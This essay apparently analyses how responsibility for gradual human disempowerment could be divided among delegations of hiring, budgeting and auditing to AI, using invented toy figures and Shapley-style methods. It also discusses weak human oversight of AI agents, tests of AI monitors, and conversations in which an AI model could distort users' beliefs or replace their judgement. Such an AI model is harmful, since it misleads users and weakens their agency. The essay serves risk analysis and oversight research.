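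A company that refuses to delegate may also lose business to companies that delegate. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, predicts that those who resist the pressure will eventually be displaced. As with rival oil producers, this displacement belongs in a company's forecast but not in v(S).

The list could also include the developers of the AI systems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one expert considered the user primarily responsible for lost human agency. Another chose the developer, because developers set the objectives and constraints that determine how much autonomy people keep.

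### Hiring, budgeting and auditing

Suppose a country's public bodies let AI systems decide whom to hire, how to spend the budget, and whether the accounts are in order. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Decisions handed to AI | Points of control lost |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| hiring | 4 |
| budgeting | 6 |
| auditing | 2 |
| hiring and budgeting | 12 |
| hiring and auditing | 10 |
| budgeting and auditing | 20 |
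| all three | 40 |

AI auditing alone reduces human control only a little, because people still prepare the accounts and would notice odd results. AI budgeting alone reduces it a bit more, but human auditors can catch its mistakes. If AI systems do both, nobody checks the spending, and the loss is 20 points instead of the 8 from adding the separate losses, so the interaction term is 12 points. The other interaction terms are 2 points for hiring with budgeting, 4 for hiring with auditing, and 10 that appear only when AI systems do all three. Once they do, nobody in the public bodies may know enough to take any of the work back.

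| Method | Hiring | Budgeting | Auditing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 30 | 28 | 78 |
| Add-one-in | 4 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 10.3 | 16.3 | 13.3 | 40 |

As in the smooth lake example, leave-one-out counts the interaction terms more than once and add-one-in leaves them out. The Shapley value gives auditing its own 2 points, half of the 4 it causes with hiring, half of the 12 it causes with budgeting, and a third of the 10 that all three cause together, for a total of 13.3.

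Once AI systems are hiring and budgeting, handing over auditing as well reduces human control by 28 points, more than two thirds of the total loss. Yet an official who studied each delegation separately would call auditing the safest of the three.

If one developer supplies all the systems and nobody else could, adding it to the list changes every share. The developer gets half of each solo loss, a third of each pair's term and a quarter of the last 10 points, 14.5 in total. Hiring's share falls to 6.5, budgeting's to 10.2 and auditing's to 8.8. The developer then has the largest share, although it delegated nothing. Anyone calculating shares therefore has to first settle the two experts' disagreement about users and developers.

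Responsibility for a permanent loss is divided differently again. Suppose people can recover only from losses below 20 points. Budgeting and auditing together are enough to reach 20, so each has half of the responsibility for the permanent loss and hiring has none. If the limit is 30 points, all three are necessary and each has a third. Whether hiring counts as a cause therefore depends on the limit, and nobody knows where such a limit lies.

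### One audit among a thousand

Suppose that auditing consists of 1,000 delegations that are all alike, one by each of 1,000 public bodies. If auditing's share is 13.3 points, each delegation's share is 0.0133 points by symmetry.

Auditing's total stays at 13.3 points if each body's delegation removes a thousandth of the control that all 1,000 remove together, whatever else the country has delegated. But suppose a single remaining human auditor could train others and raise the alarm, so that delegating audits removes no control until the last body does it. All 1,000 delegations are then necessary for that loss. The 12 points that auditing and budgeting cause together are split equally among these delegations and budgeting, so budgeting's part of that term shrinks from a half to 1/1,001. Auditing's total rises to 28.0 points, or 0.028 for each body, while hiring's share falls to 5.0 and budgeting's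 to 7.0.

The Owen value divides the loss among groups first, so auditing's total stays at 13.3 either way. But this works only if someone has decided that all the audits form one group.

Leave-one-out gives even stranger results for single audits. In the first case, keeping one human auditor preserves 0.028 points. In the second, it preserves 28, so the shares of the 1,000 audits add up to 28,000 points on a scale that ends at 100. If the full loss from auditing had instead occurred as soon as 900 bodies had handed it over, keeping one human auditor would preserve nothing.

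Proportional shares avoid these problems but require something to count. Suppose the country's public bodies delegate 8,000 hiring decisions, 1,000 budgets and 1,000 audits. Dividing 40 points by 10,000 gives each one 0.004 points, so hiring accounts for 32 of the 40 points only because there are so many applicants. Counting works better within one kind of decision, such as the 1,000 audits.

### When others delegate later

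Suppose the country hands hiring over to AI first, then budgeting, then auditing. The table shows how many points each method assigns to hiring after each step, though nothing about the hiring itself changes.

| Method | Hiring only | After budgeting | After auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Add-one-in | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Order of adoption | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 5 | 10.3 |
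| Proportional to the number of decisions | 4 | 10.7 | 32 |

Order of adoption assigns each delegation the loss it added when it happened, 4 points for hiring, 8 for budgeting and 28 for auditing, and these shares don't change afterwards. However, the last delegation is assigned most of the loss, while the first has a small share even though it made the later ones worse. The Shapley value spreads that extra loss among the delegations, but it raises hiring's share from 4 to 10.3 because of what others did. This is reasonable as a description of causes, since AI hiring is part of the reason AI auditing did so much damage. It is reasonable as a measure of blame only if the people who delegated hiring could have foreseen the later delegations. Anyone who used it to bill people for the loss would have to fix the date of the calculation or keep revising the bills.

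A body considering the next delegation needs to forecast how much human control it would remove. If AI systems already handle hiring and budgeting, handing over all the audits would reduce human control by 28 points, so the Shapley value of 13.3 and the add-one-in figure of 2 are both too low. If others have a 50% chance of delegating hiring and a 50% chance of delegating budgeting, the expected loss is 2 + 2 + 6 + 2.5 = 12.5 points.

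The last delegations may also be the most tempting. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in companies that use AI agents to develop new AI systems. The slowest stage limits the speed of this research, so each stage a company automates speeds up the whole process more than the one before. If the same applied to the public bodies, delegating the audits to AI would save the most just when it did the most damage.

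Reversing a delegation may recover much less than avoiding it would have saved. Suppose the country hires human auditors again after ten years but regains only 7 of the 28 points because the old auditors have retired. Auditing's share of the past loss is still 13.3 points, since the reversal doesn't change what happened. A minister deciding whether to reverse the delegation should use the 7 points. None of the methods produces this figure from the harm function, because v(S) describes what would have happened if the country had never delegated auditing.

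### What climate science has

Climate researchers can divide warming among emitters because they know the total (about 1.3°C by 2023), have models they can test against past temperatures, and can count emissions in tonnes. Tonnes are a useful unit because a tonne of carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a truck in Texas or a power station in India.

Nobody has a comparable total for lost control. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems they want to measure have no outside reference points. They propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and the complexity of laws as a sign of whether people can still understand them. These measures would show how much AI systems do, but somebody would have to work out how that relates to people's influence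 before using them to estimate how much influence people had lost.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of lost control concerns individuals. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among conversations that users had sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and a change in who sends feedback could explain it. Users rated these conversations above average, so complaints would be a poor warning sign.

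Even an exact count of such conversations wouldn't show how much control people across the country have lost. Somebody who sends a partner a message that Claude wrote may regret it, but that doesn't make the state less answerable to its citizens. Sharma and colleagues expect single instances to compound in a person's life. They also suggest that the effects could reach society if teams of people and AI whose output no longer reflects human values outcompete people working without AI, but they didn't measure this.

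A decision is the obvious candidate for a unit of control. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorted the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it). On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Whether people were in control of these sessions depends on how the two kinds of decision are weighted. People's share is 45 percent if planning and execution count equally, and 70 percent if only planning counts.

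Handing over more actions doesn't necessarily mean giving up control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had switched from approving every action to intervening when something went wrong. Counting only approvals would make this change look like a loss of control.

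The same research looked at nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built with Anthropic's models. A person seemed to be involved in 73 percent of the actions, and only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. The researchers sampled single actions, so they couldn't reconstruct how these combined into longer sequences. Those combinations matter most for lost control. For example, a city can reverse almost any single hiring decision, but after 8,000 of them it may have closed the office whose staff knew how to hire.

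Measurements made inside AI companies are more detailed but still lack a common unit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Pistillo and colleagues collect the published figures. Anthropic estimates that AI led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that AI agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve. Anthropic's figures imply that people review about 0.0001 percent of the agents' activity, or less. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents do 5.7 days of work for every day of human work.

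You could conclude from the first figure that people still run about three quarters of the research, and from the second that they check almost none of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues also report that people still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model. They expect companies to hand over these decisions last and consider that step much riskier than the earlier ones. Each company reports its own metrics when it chooses to, and Pistillo and colleagues conclude that no single measure shows how far the handover has gone.

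People also disagree about what counts as lost control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If that is right, the 26 percent might involve no loss of control.

Models are the weakest part of assigning these shares. Climate researchers can rerun their models without Chevron's emissions, and Tang and colleagues could rerun their simulated economies without one agent's purchase, but nobody can rerun a country without its AI auditors. Oil states provide some evidence about one interaction, the one between a government's need for taxes and its citizens' influence, but they differ from other countries in many ways besides their revenue.

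Institutions could test small parts of the harm function. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting deliberate flaws in the work of AI agents and counting how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They have found no published test of the human reviewers. A public body could plant errors in budgets under all four combinations of people or AI preparing the budget and people or AI auditing it. If far more errors survive when AI does both than the two mixed arrangements would suggest, delegating budgeting and delegating auditing reinforce each other's effect. The test would replace one guess in the table with a measured result, though it would measure undetected errors in one office, not control over society.

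### False precision and rankings

Someone could object that any number would be false precision, and the toy case makes the objection look strong. Suppose the guess about budgeting and auditing is wrong, and delegating both loses only 8 points of control, the sum of their separate losses. With everything else the same, correcting that guess raises hiring's share from 10.3 points to 14.3, an increase of almost 40 percent, even though the guess was not about hiring.

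The points may also mean nothing, since nobody can say whether falling from 100 to 90 is as bad as falling from 60 to 50. Numbering the seven situations in the table from 1 for the smallest loss to 7 for the largest keeps their order but changes the Shapley values to 1.83 for hiring, 3.33 for budgeting and 1.83 for auditing. Hiring and auditing now tie, although auditing was clearly ahead before.

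False precision can also do harm. A body that learns its share is 0.0133 points may take the figure as permission to delegate, and the other 999 bodies may do the same.

Ranking kinds of delegation requires less information than assigning them shares, because people have to judge only which of two situations would be worse, not by how much. If one act is worse than another, both alone and alongside any combination of the other acts, it has the larger leave-one-out contribution, add-one-in contribution and Shapley value. Budgeting is worse than auditing, both alone and alongside hiring, and worse than hiring, both alone and alongside auditing. It therefore comes first in both sets of Shapley values, and would do so on any scale that keeps the losses in the same order.

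Hiring and auditing fail this test because delegating hiring is worse if nothing else is delegated, but delegating auditing is worse if budgeting is delegated too. We can therefore rank budgeting first, but we can't rank the other two until we know whether AI systems are doing the budgeting. Although this ranking is incomplete, the country still learns from it that auditing becomes more dangerous to hand over once AI systems do the budgeting.

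Some criteria for such rankings already exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends basing the level of human oversight on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing it only when agents have proved reliable. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes delegation by how much control the user transfers, what the user checks afterwards, and whether the user takes control back. Both sets of criteria apply to single actions or users. Ranking delegations by their effect on society would also require considering whether others are making the same choice and whether the human alternative would remain available.

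Existing rankings of autonomy can't substitute for a measure of lost control. In a June report on how people use its models, Anthropic (2026) rated how much freedom users leave Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations and translations were near the bottom, and apps, websites, games and presentations were near the top. Yet designing a game doesn't reduce society's control, while checking accounts, which leaves Claude little choice, reduces it by 28 points in the toy case once AI systems do the rest of the tasks.

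A ranking of delegations can't determine each one's share of responsibility, but a government can use it to decide which to restrict first, and that is probably the more urgent use.

### Which method could do the job

The Shapley value could divide the loss within one institution, or among a few kinds of decision, if the institution chose a measure that people accept, such as undetected errors or the time needed to take a decision back. The institution would also have to describe the person who decides in the comparison world, fix the list of delegations and the date before calculating, and test at least the combinations it expects to matter most. Three kinds of decision have only eight combinations, which a large ministry could try in different offices. It could then divide each kind's share equally among delegations that are alike, as with the 1,000 audits. It should report the range of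 shares that fits the tests rather than a single precise figure.

The method doesn't yet extend to a whole society. The interactions that most worry Kulveit and colleagues are between the economy, culture and the state, and no office experiment can include them. Proportional shares would require a known total and a unit that means the same in a court as in a bank. Until both are available, a figure for one bank's share of society's lost control would be mostly guesswork. The evidence supports at most a ranking of kinds of delegation.

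Dividing the loss afterwards also assumes that people still control the courts that would collect the money. If the loss of control were permanent, even a correctly calculated share would be useless. Shares could help with partial losses from which people can recover, but a permanent loss has to be prevented, so each institution needs to forecast how much its next delegation would add to the risk. A bank that is about to let a model approve its loans should therefore ask how many other banks are doing the same, who will check the model, and whether it could still find people to make the decisions in ten years.
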